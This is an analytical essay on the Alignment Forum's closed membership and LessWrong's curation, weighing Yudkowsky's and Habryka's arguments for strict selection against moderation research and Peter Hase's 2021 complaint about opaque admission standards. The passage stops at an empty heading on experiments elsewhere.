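The argument for strict selection is about as old as LessWrong. Yudkowsky made it in his 2009 essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", which he meant to apply to online communities in general. In 2021 Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, gave more specific reasons for keeping the Alignment Forum's membership small.

### Why gardens die

In Yudkowsky's account, a forum attracts knowledgeable people because the discussion there is good. Then someone joins who makes it slightly worse. He does more harm if he is just articulate enough that other members feel obliged to correct him, because he then takes over the conversation. Established members have invested in the forum and mostly stay, but good newcomers become less likely to join. Once a second poor contributor arrives and the two start talking to each other, the established members with the highest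 standards and the best alternatives leave.

The community could stop this at any stage, but banning one tiresome person always seems intolerant. Yudkowsky thought people from academia were especially likely to call it censorship, because universities charge so much for admission that few disruptive people get in. He also suspected that an egalitarian instinct to stop any leader from becoming too powerful contributed to the objections. He wanted moderators to act early and members to back them, because by the time a moderator is certain, it is too late.

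The losses this argument describes are easy for moderators to miss. Moderators hear from the person whose comment they delete, but rarely from a researcher who has stopped visiting. If they go by complaints, they will tend to moderate too little.

However, Yudkowsky's practical advice was mostly about voting. He told readers who hesitated to downvote a seemingly bad comment that their judgment would be right at least nine times out of ten. A forum that anyone can join could follow this advice completely, so the essay supports a high bar for content but offers little guidance on who should be a member.

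He relied on his own experience, often as the person running the server, and the only declining community he named was Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. One commenter replied that he had seen enough forums killed by abusive moderators to look carefully before joining a new one. Neither counted cases. Another commenter thought a healthy discussion needed some mediocre comments, so that people felt relaxed enough to make simple observations.

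### Evidence from larger sites

In the early 1990s, the internet provider America Online gave its customers access to Usenet, which was overwhelmed by the newcomers. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) studied NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories that largely survived a similar influx. They credited consistent enforcement by its leaders, moderation by ordinary members, and software that supported the forum's norms.

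NoSleep wasn't unusual. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed over 45 million comments from ten forums, including NoSleep, to which Reddit had begun automatically subscribing every new user. One grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. Across the ten, the average comment score fell by about 0.35 points during the first six months, then settled about 0.3 points above its original level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer.

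These results count against the idea that newcomers inevitably ruin a forum, but they give some support to moderation. In months when moderators deleted more than about 10% of a forum's comments, scores were about 0.6 points higher. The study's opening summary also credits strong moderation with fewer complaints, but that association was not statistically significant.

Newcomers vote too, so higher scores may only mean that they liked each other's comments. A study of this kind could miss the loss Yudkowsky worried about most, where a few of the best members leave and many new people are happy without them. That loss would matter less to a nature photography forum, one of the ten studied, than to a forum that depends on a few dozen specialists.

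Facebook Groups are a closer comparison to the Alignment Forum's review queue, because a group's leaders can choose to review every post before it appears. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared thousands of groups that turned this setting on with similar groups that didn't. In the groups that turned it on, posts fell from about 80 a day to about 30, while comments per post rose from 7.6 to 13.4 within four weeks. The share of posts that members reported as objectionable fell from 0.75% to 0.10% in these groups, and fell much less in the comparison groups.

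The researchers took this as a sign of better posts. The drop in reports supports that reading, but the comments are weaker evidence, since members with fewer posts to choose from will comment more on each. Total comments fell by over 40%. People also submitted fewer posts over the weeks, from 76 a day to 58, even though leaders kept approving about 63% of them. It isn't clear whether the people who stopped submitting would have written good posts or bad ones.

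Groups with approvals got these results by checking posts, and any member could still submit one.

### Habryka's reasons for a closed membership

Habryka gave his reasons in public replies to the doctoral student who had applied for membership and heard nothing. He wrote that almost all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the Forum agreed they wouldn't take part in an open one, because open internet forums are nearly always poor. The restriction gave the site almost all its value for them, because they could rely on what they read there and link to it without worrying about what else a visitor might see.

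If this is right, it is his strongest reason, because an open Forum would have lacked the people who made it worth joining. But he didn't say how many researchers the team had asked or what it had asked them, and people are not always good at predicting what they will put up with.

The team published a survey of people invited to the Forum's beta test, which 34 of them answered. Respondents rated whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute less or more, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The average was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. They had all been invited to a closed site, so they don't represent the field well. Still, the connection to an open forum doesn't seem to have put them off, provided that somebody filtered what they read on the Alignment Forum itself.

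The researchers also had narrow tastes. *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that they rated new theoretical alignment research 4.4 out of 5 and ordinary forecasting of advanced AI 2.2, meaning they wanted to see the latter roughly every three or four months. Even an excellent forecasting post could therefore be unwelcome to most of them. This is a reason to select for relevance as well as quality, but again it is a reason to select posts rather than members. If administrators checked every post, researchers could have the feed they wanted however many members there were.

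Habryka also argued that a completely separate site would never have reached critical mass. It is hard to get people to check several websites regularly, many of the researchers the team most wanted already read LessWrong, and earlier alignment forums had usually failed for lack of participants. The team had some direct evidence of this, having just replaced one such forum. The argument explains why the two sites share a database. It also makes some kind of filter necessary, since otherwise the Forum would show the same posts as LessWrong, but it doesn't imply that the filter has to be a small membership. A team member later wished that alignment researchers had another forum, now that the field was much bigger, which suggests that critical mass had become less of a worry.

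Habryka thought trial memberships would be worse than no trials because people hate having things taken away from them. Almost everyone the team consulted expected people who failed a trial to be disappointed or angry, even if the team had clearly warned them. Habryka had felt this way himself after internships that he knew were unlikely to lead to a job. Angry people might attack the team in public, which would make the Forum less attractive to everyone else.

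This argument is plausible, but it rests on what people expected and on one man's experience with internships, and the team doesn't seem to have held any trials. Refusing to hold them had also disappointed an applicant and led to a public complaint. Habryka also objected that someone who failed a trial would be completely shut out of the discussion, whereas under the system he was defending, anyone can comment on the LessWrong copy.

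More concretely, he estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. If a site got 20 submissions a day (an invented number), or 140 a week, two or three people working 40-hour weeks would have about 34 to 51 minutes for each. That is about right for reading a long post and writing a useful reply.

But the applicant had suggested something that took much less work, a single sentence to authors who asked why their work hadn't been promoted. Habryka was then handling one or two requests for promotion a month and thought he could easily manage ten times as many. By August the team was promising at least a sentence to everyone whose submission it rejected. The estimate may have been correct for detailed feedback, but the team evidently had enough staff to give a basic explanation.

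A shortage of staff is also an odd reason to keep membership small. Members' posts skip the queue, so every reliable author the team leaves out adds to the administrators' work.

Habryka argued for posting on LessWrong first because of its effect on authors, not readers. From interviews with users, he had found that people who expect an audience on LessWrong and treat the Alignment Forum as a bonus publish earlier and are less resentful if nobody promotes their work. He conceded that the system was worse for people who saw little value in a LessWrong audience, because they did all the work up front with even less certainty than a journal would give them. The benefit to authors is still a good reason to publish first and judge afterwards. The team kept that order when it opened the queue to everyone, so the approach doesn't depend on a closed membership.

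Another person who had helped design the Forum thought it was hard to tell who would make a suitable member, so the team had set a very high and therefore opaque standard and tried to make membership matter as little as possible. He argued that a more open forum might be fine for a while and then slowly get worse, and that it is much easier to open a forum later than to close it again. Facebook's group leaders do manage to tighten the rules by checking posts, often after a sudden rise in activity and reported posts, but taking membership away from existing members would presumably be much harder. His argument therefore favours caution about granting permanent rights, although after reading more of the discussion he was fairly persuaded that the Forum should be more open to outside participation.

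### Membership as a seat on a committee

Habryka thought the applicant was comparing the wrong things. In his view, a conference is open if people can submit papers, even if they can't join the committee that selects them. Anyone could write a LessWrong post and message an administrator about promoting it, which seemed to him much less trouble than submitting to a journal. Outsiders could also comment beneath research on LessWrong, which journals seldom allow. Habryka likened membership to committee seats and editorial posts, which in his experience were harder to get and more opaque.

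A Forum member replied that academics wouldn't see it this way, because anyone can submit to a conference, while at the time only members could post directly to the Forum. Even he hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission. The review queue has since addressed much of this objection.

The comparison has another weakness, at least for machine learning. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions in 2021. That is nearly one reviewer per paper, so the selection of reviewers can't have been very strict. Reviewers also have to submit their own papers for review, so the comparison offers no precedent for letting Forum members post without review.

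### What a filter gains and what it loses

The team accepts that its selection will involve some mistakes. *Welcome & FAQ!* describes the aim as a place where researchers can trust that everything they read will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good contributions that the Forum turns away or never promotes. Whether this trade is sensible depends on how many good posts there are and how accurately they are identified.

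The numbers in this example are invented. A forum gets 20 submissions a day, of which 2 are worth reading. Its filter passes 80% of the good posts and 5% of the bad ones, so readers see 1.6 good posts and 0.9 bad ones a day. The share of posts worth reading rises from 10% to 64%. The filter also rejects 0.4 good posts a day, or about 146 a year.

A filter that rejects a fifth of the good posts can still help readers, because their time is limited. Suppose a researcher can open three posts a day. On the unfiltered site, choosing at random, she would find 0.3 good posts a day, or about 110 a year. On the filtered site, she could open everything and find 584 a year, over five times as many. The best argument for strict selection is that readers can gain a great deal from a filter even if it treats some authors unfairly.

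The result depends heavily on the filter's accuracy, as these variations show:

| Good posts passed | Bad posts passed | Posts shown per day | Share worth reading | Good posts lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 20 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 64% | 146 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.2 | 31% | 146 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 53% | 365 |
| 50% | 20% | 4.6 | 22% | 365 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 10% | 639 |

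The share of posts worth reading depends mostly on keeping bad posts out. If the filter passes 20% of bad posts instead of 5%, that share falls by half, even though no more good posts are lost. In the last row, the filter passes good and bad posts at the same rate. It might look as selective as the original filter because it shows readers equally few posts, but the share worth reading is no higher than it would be with no filter, and most of the good posts are gone.

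The case also weakens as submissions improve. If 10 of the 20 were worth reading, the original filter would raise the share from 50% to 94% but reject 730 good posts a year. Someone opening three posts a day would find less than twice as many good ones as without the filter, compared with more than five times as many in the original example. A standard that made sense when most submissions were poor can therefore become too strict as they improve.

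### How accurate selection is likely to be

Academic conferences give some idea of how accurate selection is likely to be. In an experiment at NeurIPS, Beygelzimer and colleagues sent 882 papers to two independent committees, with several reviewers on each. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite decisions.

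As a rough test, we can treat one committee's decisions as correct. By that standard, the other committee passed about 49% of the good papers and 15% of the bad ones. At those rates, 27% of the posts in the invented forum's feed would be worth reading, and the forum would reject about 370 good posts a year. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the committee treated as correct also made mistakes. Even so, the researcher who opens three posts a day would find more than twice as many good ones as she would by choosing at random.

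Stricter selection made the committees' choices more arbitrary. If NeurIPS had accepted only the roughly 3% of papers that its committees chose for talks, about 89% of one committee's choices would not have been on the other's list. That is only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% at the conference's actual acceptance rate. The organisers noted that choosing papers for talks may be more subjective because it also considers how many people would be interested. Choosing posts to curate may be more subjective for the same reason.

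There is little reason to think selection is easier in alignment, which has fewer settled methods than machine learning as a whole. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one of the Forum's organisers asked people to review the previous year's work, wrote that shared standards of quality are hard to create, and encouraged those who wanted a better review process to help. But the Forum's mistakes do less harm than a conference's, because a rejected post stays on LessWrong and a member can promote it later.

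LessWrong's votes also make the filter harder to justify, because readers can already choose posts by LessWrong karma or the Forum's separate score. Selection by members and administrators has to find good posts better than those scores do to justify excluding some good posts by mistake. The team's published reasons for a closed Forum don't include that comparison.

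## The case that the Alignment Forum's gate is opaque and favours insiders

Habryka defended the small membership in reply to Peter Hase, an applicant who was then a doctoral student working on interpretability at the University of North Carolina. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Hase (2021) described trying for months to join the Forum without success. Going by the intervals he gives, he published it in about May 2021. It is the best-documented complaint about the Forum's membership, because the administrators replied publicly and confirmed most of the facts.

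### Three applications and a refusal

In August 2020 Hase started writing a long review of interpretability research, and Owen Shen of the University of California, San Diego, joined him. Shen was already a Forum member. Hase applied for membership twice that year through the site's form, adding details about his research and doctorate the second time. Nobody replied to either application.

In December Shen wrote to a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. Shen and Hase declined, since Shen could post it on the Forum himself. Hase then applied a third time, explained that he was working with a member, and again heard nothing. A week before the review was due, Shen asked once more. Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators promoted them. He thought this was probably six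 months after his first application.

Shen posted the review, *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* (Hase and Shen, 2021), on 9 April. Rohin Shah, one of the eight people who could promote other users' posts in 2019, called it great and recommended it. Hase had co-written the review but couldn't answer readers' comments on the Forum, so Shen answered them and fixed the typos. A moderator had offered to promote any comments Hase left on the LessWrong copy, so he could reply, but only with somebody else's help.

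A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed anything. A moderator said the team wouldn't make Hase a member and that his posts would do just as well on LessWrong. It then turned out that nobody was responsible for adding members. The moderator didn't want to decide alone, and soon wrote that he was too busy to look into it for a few weeks. Hase published his complaint about two weeks after that.

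### A standard that candidates can't see

Hase accepted that the Forum needed a high bar, but objected that outsiders couldn't tell how high it was. Habryka replied that the team basically never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that it thought was good. Hase pointed out that this was clearer and stricter than anything on the form. He asked the team to publish its acceptance rate or examples of records that had been good enough, and asked whether his own qualified.

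Real examples would probably help candidates more than an acceptance rate would. If the team accepted 2% of applicants, its standard could be very high, or most applicants might never have worked on alignment. Examples would show candidates whether three conference papers count for more than thirty good comments.

Other people had the same difficulty. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, *how does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a user asked for more detail about what the moderators wanted. The user was happy for moderators to use their judgment rather than fixed criteria, but thought people would work towards the standard if they knew what it was.

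### Trust and personal contacts

Hase warned that the Forum could look like an "old boys' club" because membership depended so heavily on trust. He got answers only through a friend who was a member, and the review reached the Forum without a moderator's approval only because that friend posted it. If two non-members had written the same text, they would have had to wait for someone to promote it.

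The Forum's own description of its members gives this complaint some support. *Welcome & FAQ!* says they were researchers at organisations that included MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, together with their collaborators. It says the Forum is also meant for people with no professional or social connection to these places. Such people can contribute without being members, but few of them seem to have had members' powers. This doesn't prove favouritism, because in a small field one would expect many of the best researchers to work at the main organisations or with people who do.

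Hase's story is mixed evidence of favouritism. He had written a well-received review with Shen, a member who contacted the moderators for him three times, and he still didn't get in. Habryka thought the personal approach had probably slowed things down. Shen had used Facebook Messenger to write to someone who wasn't very involved with the Forum and who treated the messages as an informal chat between friends. Habryka said the team usually answered messages sent through the site's chat button within 24 hours, even at Christmas. Hase hadn't known it was a chat button, and Shen had used it years before but had since hidden it and forgotten about it.

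Hase therefore got information through a contact, but not membership. This is clearer evidence of opacity than of favouritism, although the two are related, because when the official procedure is unclear, people ask whoever they know, and a candidate who knows nobody can't.

### Waiting and hoping

Hase's main complaint was that the process felt passive. He knew of nothing an author could do except post on LessWrong and hope that a member would come across the text and like it, which he called "a waiting-and-hoping game". He welcomed Habryka's reply that authors could message the team after a day and get a clear answer within another day.

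He also suggested splitting the Forum into two channels, one for members and one for new posters, so that members could find new authors' work without going to LessWrong. Habryka was still worried that a fully separate Forum would lose its critical mass, but he thought the biggest obstacle was staff time. He said a small dedicated team would make a different relationship between the sites much more feasible.

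Hase also disputed the prediction that rejected authors would be angrier if the team gave them only brief explanations. He seems right to argue that if the team promised only one sentence, people would have no reason to feel cheated when they got one, and that they would surely be angrier to get nothing.

### Entering through a rationality forum

Hase's remaining objection was to LessWrong itself. Many of his readers were academics who followed him on Twitter, and he didn't want the review to appear only on a site that he, and probably most newcomers, thought of as a place to discuss rationality. He imagined recommending a great AI safety forum to a colleague and then having to explain that she could post there only through a different community's website.

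He thought this would harm the field as well as its authors. Most AI researchers still considered worries about long-term AI safety fringe, he wrote, and candidates for professorships avoided the subject in job talks because raising it would lose them an offer. LessWrong also prominently featured essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become politically controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*. Hase feared that AI safety could become politicised as climate change had, though he added that he might be worrying too much. Habryka agreed that the association carried some risk. The team had discussed it at length when it set up the Forum and had decided that the benefits outweighed it.

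These are one academic's predictions about his colleagues, and nobody in the exchange had counted how many researchers the arrangement put off. But some Forum users agreed with him. One expected an outside researcher to follow a link to the Forum, try to comment and fail. This user thought the researcher would be unlikely to think of commenting on LessWrong instead, and might feel that doing so was low-status. The same user had been on the Forum for some time without learning that members regularly promoted LessWrong comments to the Forum.

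Academic venues have barriers too, and both they and the Forum seem reasonably open to people who already know how they work. Hase had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his post onto the Forum. Habryka, who isn't an academic, thought a conference was much harder to get into. A Forum member added that anonymous review is open in theory, but in practice authors have to follow norms that only academics know and that often have little to do with quality.

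The difference matters more for the Forum because its subject is broader than the community that runs it. In a later discussion, a user thought it would be odd to expect people to have read Yudkowsky's Sequences before posting on the Forum about how neural networks work internally. A member of the team replied that he was personally much more interested in reading about this from people who had. He thought such research needed an understanding of probability, causality and the philosophy of science that wasn't standard in machine learning, and he didn't mind where people learned it. A statistician who has never visited LessWrong could easily meet that standard. But a busy administrator could probably recognise familiar language more quickly than they could assess what the statistician knows.

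### What the administrators conceded

Habryka apologised and accepted several of the criticisms. He agreed that Hase should have been able to answer comments on his own review. A bug let a post's first author do this but not a co-author, and Habryka promised to fix it within the week. He said "information submission" would be a better name for the application, since the team never meant to reply to applications. He also thought the process of becoming a member was confusing.

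Readers also found that the Forum showed a comment box and submit button to visitors who weren't logged in. If a non-member wrote something there and then logged in, the box disappeared, with no obvious way to recover the text. Habryka called this a terrible experience and promised to fix that too. When somebody suggested that confused users should read the FAQ, a member replied that he had never noticed it.

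Habryka said the team had considered Hase's record and decided that it wasn't yet enough, although he thought the review was great. Hase would have needed more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But Habryka thought he might have "a particular blindspot around transparency work", meaning interpretability. He hadn't looked much at the literature, and he thought the other moderators hadn't either. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators missed much of their work. He had recently come to think the subject was more important, and said he might later feel silly for having thought Hase fell short.

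If the Alignment Forum's administrators don't follow a research area, they can miss nearly everyone in it, and readers may not notice because they never see the missing work. By contrast, a filter that rejects a fifth of good candidates at random still admits most of the good candidates from every area.

The readers seem to have wanted this kind of research. In the team's survey of early users, new alignment research based on machine learning scored 4.2 out of 5, just below theoretical work. Explanations and summaries of existing research, which make up much of the review, scored 3.7.

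### What changed and what didn't

The team opened the review queue in August 2021, within a few months of the complaint. Habryka had outlined a similar system in his replies to Hase, so the complaint very probably contributed to it.

| Complaint in 2021 | Position since August 2021 |
|---|---|
| Authors can only wait and hope | Non-members can submit work and get a decision |
| Rejected authors get no reason | At least a sentence for a rejected text, but no such promise to people who want to be members |
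| Nobody explains that members act as curators | The FAQ explains it |
| Nobody answers applications | The FAQ mentions no application and describes membership as something the team may offer |
| No acceptance rate or examples of successful records | Still none |
| Academics have to go through LessWrong | Every submission still appears there |

These changes help people who want to publish on the Forum much more than people who want to join it. A candidate for membership now knows that several members need to be excited about her work, but not how many or what usually excites them.

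The last row is awkward for an academic like Hase. If the administrators reject a submission, the text appears only on LessWrong, which Hase wanted to avoid. Habryka had considered letting authors choose between the Forum and no publication at all, but he expected this to be messy. He also recognised that his plan would tie the two sites more closely.

Between 2024 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a complaint about membership as detailed as Hase's, or a comparable account of getting in. This could be because the queue gives most authors what they want, or because outsiders have stopped trying. There is some evidence that academics are still poorly served. The planners of *An Alignment Journal* write that online forums generally lack "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". In *an alignment journal features and policies*, they argue that no existing venue has a strong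 claim to be the main destination for alignment research, which is what the Forum's team had hoped to create. The planners are likely to see a gap that a new journal could fill, but Hase, who had no journal to promote, had described much the same problem.

### Whether the refusal was a mistake

By the time of the refusal, Hase had a respectable record. His website lists three papers accepted between 2019 and 2020, all on interpreting or explaining models, and a conference had named him an outstanding reviewer. Later in 2021 CHAI, one of the organisations from which the Forum had planned to recruit moderators, invited him to give a talk. In 2022 he oversaw the review of a group of papers as an area chair for the interpretability track of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. ACL, another such conference, named him an outstanding area chair the following year.

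Habryka had compared Forum membership to a seat on a conference committee, and about a year after the Forum turned Hase down, he helped select interpretability research for a conference. He later did a residency at Anthropic, where he worked on AI safety. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Filan (2024) interviewed him at length about his research and its relevance to safety. According to *Peter Hase*, his staff page at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, he now works on two grant programmes, one of them on interpretability.

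Most of this happened after the team decided, so it doesn't show that the decision was careless. Conferences also choose people for a somewhat different purpose. A good area chair has to recognise sound research on language models, which may have little to do with alignment. And large conferences can't be nearly as selective as the Forum.

Even so, the refusal was probably a false negative, at least for posting. He had co-written a review that both Habryka and Shah thought was great, and checking his next post in advance would probably not have protected readers from anything. It is less clear whether he should also have been able to promote other people's posts. The team had little evidence of how he would use that power, but this is true of almost any candidate.

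It isn't publicly known whether Hase ever became a member. In February 2026 his Forum profile still listed a single post, the 2021 review, and didn't show his membership status. A member who never posts would have the same profile as an outsider who gave up. *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies* shows little activity on LessWrong beyond his exchange with Habryka. The refusal may have put him off, or he may have preferred to publish at conferences. His career doesn't seem to have suffered, so if the refusal did any lasting harm, it was mostly to the Forum's readers.

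### A newcomer's complaint

Some time after these changes, a newcomer complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that LessWrong had kept out an unfamiliar voice. The newcomer had submitted a first post proposing a measure of AI alignment based on the survival of life. The first feedback was that the post was too simple, so the newcomer added detail, and then heard that it was too complex. A moderator reportedly said that he had a policy of not reading the post closely enough to judge it, and that he didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer tried private messages and email, then posted in an open discussion thread, and LessWrong banned the account.

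Rewriting a text twice for someone who hadn't read it properly would frustrate most people, but this story is much weaker evidence than Hase's. It is about LessWrong's check on new users, not the Alignment Forum's membership, and it gives the moderators' side only in the sentences that the newcomer chose to quote. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow, and the newcomer agreed that the order of the paragraphs could be better. Hase's review, by contrast, had impressed the people who ran the Alignment Forum.

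The newcomer reasonably wondered how many others had received the same response. But a moderator who rejects mostly confused first posts will get many complaints like this one even if he makes very few mistakes.

### From one case to a rate

Hase's case suggests that the team turns away some suitable candidates, but we can infer very little from it about what share of them are turned away. Most people who get no reply to an application presumably don't write a public essay about it, and those who do may have unusually strong cases for membership.

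A single public complaint does little to show whether the team has wrongly refused a handful of people or dozens. Suppose, for illustration, that each person the team wrongly refuses has a 5% chance of complaining in public. If it has wrongly refused *n* people, the chance of exactly one complaint is *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1). That chance is about 20% whether *n* is five or 50, and it peaks at 38% when *n* is around 20. If the team had admitted 50 suitable people over the same period, five wrongful refusals would mean that it had turned away 9% of suitable candidates, and 50 would mean half.

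The case is much better evidence about the procedure, because most of what happened to Hase was policy. The team didn't reply to anyone who filled in the form, it published no examples for any candidate, and its unfamiliarity with interpretability would have affected other people in that area. None of this depends on whether Hase deserved to get in. If the team has kept the old forms, it could estimate the rate itself by asking specialists in each area to judge a sample of the applicants it never invited.

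## Whether selection concentrates attention on a few authors

Hase feared that the Forum could look like an old boys' club. A related fear is that selection keeps readers' attention on the same few authors. This combines three claims that need different evidence. Counting is enough to show that a few authors get most of the attention. Showing that moderators concentrate attention more than votes alone would requires knowing how curated posts would have done without curation. Showing that the extra attention is undeserved requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how many people saw the post.

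### How concentrated attention is

LessWrong publishes a list of its top users by karma. Yudkowsky is first with 163,110 points, about twice as many as the user in second place and ten times as many as the one in 50th. The top ten hold about 41% of the top 50's karma. The list covers 185,779 accounts but doesn't give their total karma, so we can't calculate the top 50's share of it.

Karma accumulates for as long as an account exists, so the ranking reflects the site's history more than what people read now. Said Achmiz, who was banned in 2025, is still 44th. One person can also appear twice, as with Viliam (24th) and Viliam_Bur (33rd), which are apparently the same man's accounts. Their combined karma would put him eighth.

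Said's *History of LessWrong* (2018) charted the 100 authors who had written the most posts and those whose posts had generated the most discussion. A commenter who seems to have been on the team said that the median number of comments per post had risen a bit since the relaunch, while the average had probably stayed about the same. He attributed this mostly to one author, Scott Alexander, who had taken his very busy comment sections to his own blog.

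Of the 50 highest-scoring LessWrong posts of 2026 up to 21 May, 47 are listed under a single author, and those 47 posts come from 38 people. Yudkowsky wrote three. Seven others wrote two each: habryka, jenn, Martin Sustrik, Ihor Kendiukhov, Jan Kulveit, RobertM and LawrenceC. These eight authors wrote 36% of the 47 posts and received 34% of the points.

Some concentration is normal. Stack Overflow's *Power laws* (2011) found that activity on question-and-answer sites fits Lotka's law fairly well. Under this law, the number of people who make *n* contributions is proportional to 1/*n*², so for every 100 people who contribute once, about 25 contribute twice and 11 three times. If we take the 30 authors with one post on LessWrong's list as the starting point, the law predicts the numbers in the last column:

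| Posts in the 2026 top 50 | Authors | Authors expected under Lotka's law |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 30 |
| Two | 7 | 7.5 |
| Three | 1 | 3.3 |
| Four or more | 0 | 8.5 |

The list is less concentrated among a few authors than the law predicts. The comparison is rough because the law describes everything people contribute, whereas the list includes only selected posts, and hardly anyone could write four of those in under five months.

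Only six of the 38 authors are also among the 50 users with the most karma (Yudkowsky, Raemon, habryka, Viliam, ryan_greenblatt and jefftk). They wrote nine of the year's 47 most popular posts, or 19%, and received 24% of the points. By contrast, users in the karma top 50 wrote all five of LessWrong's highest-scoring posts of all time, including two by Yudkowsky. Five posts are a small sample, and old posts have had longer to collect votes, but the difference doesn't suggest that the same people are becoming more dominant on the site.

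This count covers only hits, but a newcomer's difficulties probably begin among posts that never get past ten points. Some authors who look new may be well known elsewhere, since 18 of the 50 posts link to another site, usually the author's own blog. The scores also include any effect the moderators had, so they can't show how posts would have fared on votes alone.

The team's published figures group users by account age. Bloom (2019), in *Data analysis of LW*, found that new users were posting about as much as new users had in the past and were voting and viewing more, while commenting had declined. These figures don't measure how many people read the new users' posts.

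A count of Alignment Forum posts per author would address Hase's complaint more directly, but nobody seems to have published one. Although a few people do most of the promoting there, they could still promote a wide range of authors.

The closest thing to a full study covers the Effective Altruism Forum, a neighbouring site that uses the same software. Brooks collected its posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 and ranked authors with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the post's author, with more weight if the commenter also attracted many comments. The authors ranked second and third scored 8.9 and 6.2 times as much, respectively, as the author ranked 37th.

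Toby Tremlett, whose job is to make that forum a good place for discussion, ranked first. These rankings are hard to interpret because an employee who runs a site's discussion threads will attract a lot of comments even if nobody favours his posts.

### Why the popularity of curated posts proves little

*1/9/2018 Update* (2018) explains that the team expects curation to bring posts more readers, partly because the curated section changes slowly, which makes it easier to follow. The size of the effect is much harder to establish.

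Suppose curated posts averaged 150 karma and other frontpage posts averaged 15 (invented numbers). Curation might have caused the gap, moderators might have noticed the posts because they already had 120 karma, or voters and moderators might both have liked the posts because they were good. All three are probably true to some extent, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

Even a large effect on posts needn't make attention more concentrated among authors. Imagine ten authors, one with 5,000 views and the other nine with 500 each. The leading author has 53% of the 9,500 views. If curation brings 2,000 more views to one post, the result depends on whose post it is:

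| Who receives the 2,000 extra views | Leading author's share of all views |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 53% |
| The leading author | 61% |
| One of the other nine | 43% |

Curation makes attention more concentrated only if established authors get a larger share of the views it adds than of other views. If the leading author had 53% of views and moderators' choices, over time, gave that author 53% of the extra views, the author's share would stay at 53%.

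In the 2026 count, the 50 users with the most karma wrote 19% of the year's highest-scoring posts, which gives a rough benchmark. If they also wrote about 19% of the posts that moderators curated over the same months, the moderators favoured them about as much as the voters did. A much higher share would mean that the moderators added to the concentration, and a much lower share would mean that they reduced it.

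*The featured page* records a simpler objection from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who complained that a proposed page of featured posts would bring popular posts more views and the rest fewer. The proposal apparently included a cutoff of 100 karma, which would exclude overlooked posts. LessWrong's curation has no such threshold, so the objection applies to it only if the moderators mostly choose posts that are already popular.

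For at least one quarter, the team set itself the goal of increasing a figure that favoured very popular posts, based on each post's karma raised to the power of 1.2. *[Team Update] Why we spent Q3 optimizing for karma* explains that the team thought a single post with 100 karma was worth more than four with 25 each. Under the formula, the single post counts for 251 and the four smaller ones for about 190 together. This rewards concentration among posts rather than authors, since an unknown writer's one post with 100 karma adds more to the figure than a regular's four posts with 25 each.

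### How to test the effect of curation

The easiest test would use records the team presumably already has. It would compare the views and votes each curated post gained in the week after curation with those that similar uncurated frontpage posts gained in the same week. The uncurated posts would be the same age, cover similar subjects, and have about the same karma and recent growth on the day of curation.

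For example, suppose a post has 80 karma when moderators curate it and gains 40 more in a week, while similar posts gain an average of 10. The estimated effect of curation is 30 points. Comparing the curated post's final 120 with the site's average would greatly exaggerate that effect.

Matching can't remove every difference, though. The moderators chose this post for some quality, such as an unusually clear explanation, that might have led readers to recommend it to their friends anyway. To avoid that problem, the moderators could toss a coin after agreeing on a post to decide whether to curate it immediately or two weeks later. The delayed posts would show how posts that moderators like just as much do without curation during those two weeks, and no author would lose the promotion.

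At three posts a week, each group would have about 78 posts after a year. If the natural logarithm of the gain in views has a standard deviation of about 1 (a guess), the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 57%. That is probably enough, since an email to so many subscribers should have a larger effect on most posts.

A two-week delay is too short to show whether curation helps an author's later posts, because many authors won't publish again in that time. To test this, the team would need to shortlist four posts a week, curate three of them at random, and follow all four authors for a year. The team might dislike leaving a good post to chance, but in a week with four good candidates and three places, one has to be left out anyway.

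The team doesn't seem to have published results from any such test, or even a comparison of views before and after curation. It can run experiments, as it did with its recommendation service in 2024.

In *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone with access to that site's view counts thought they were a poor sign of quality and that publishing them would do harm. This is a reasonable argument against putting a counter on every post, because authors might start writing for clicks, but it is a much weaker argument against publishing one average for a year's curated posts.

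Measuring the homepage and the email separately would also help. Grays Boron, a new visitor who had read about the curated section in the FAQ, was puzzled about where to find it. If other visitors have the same difficulty, most of the effect may come from the email.

### What experiments elsewhere have found

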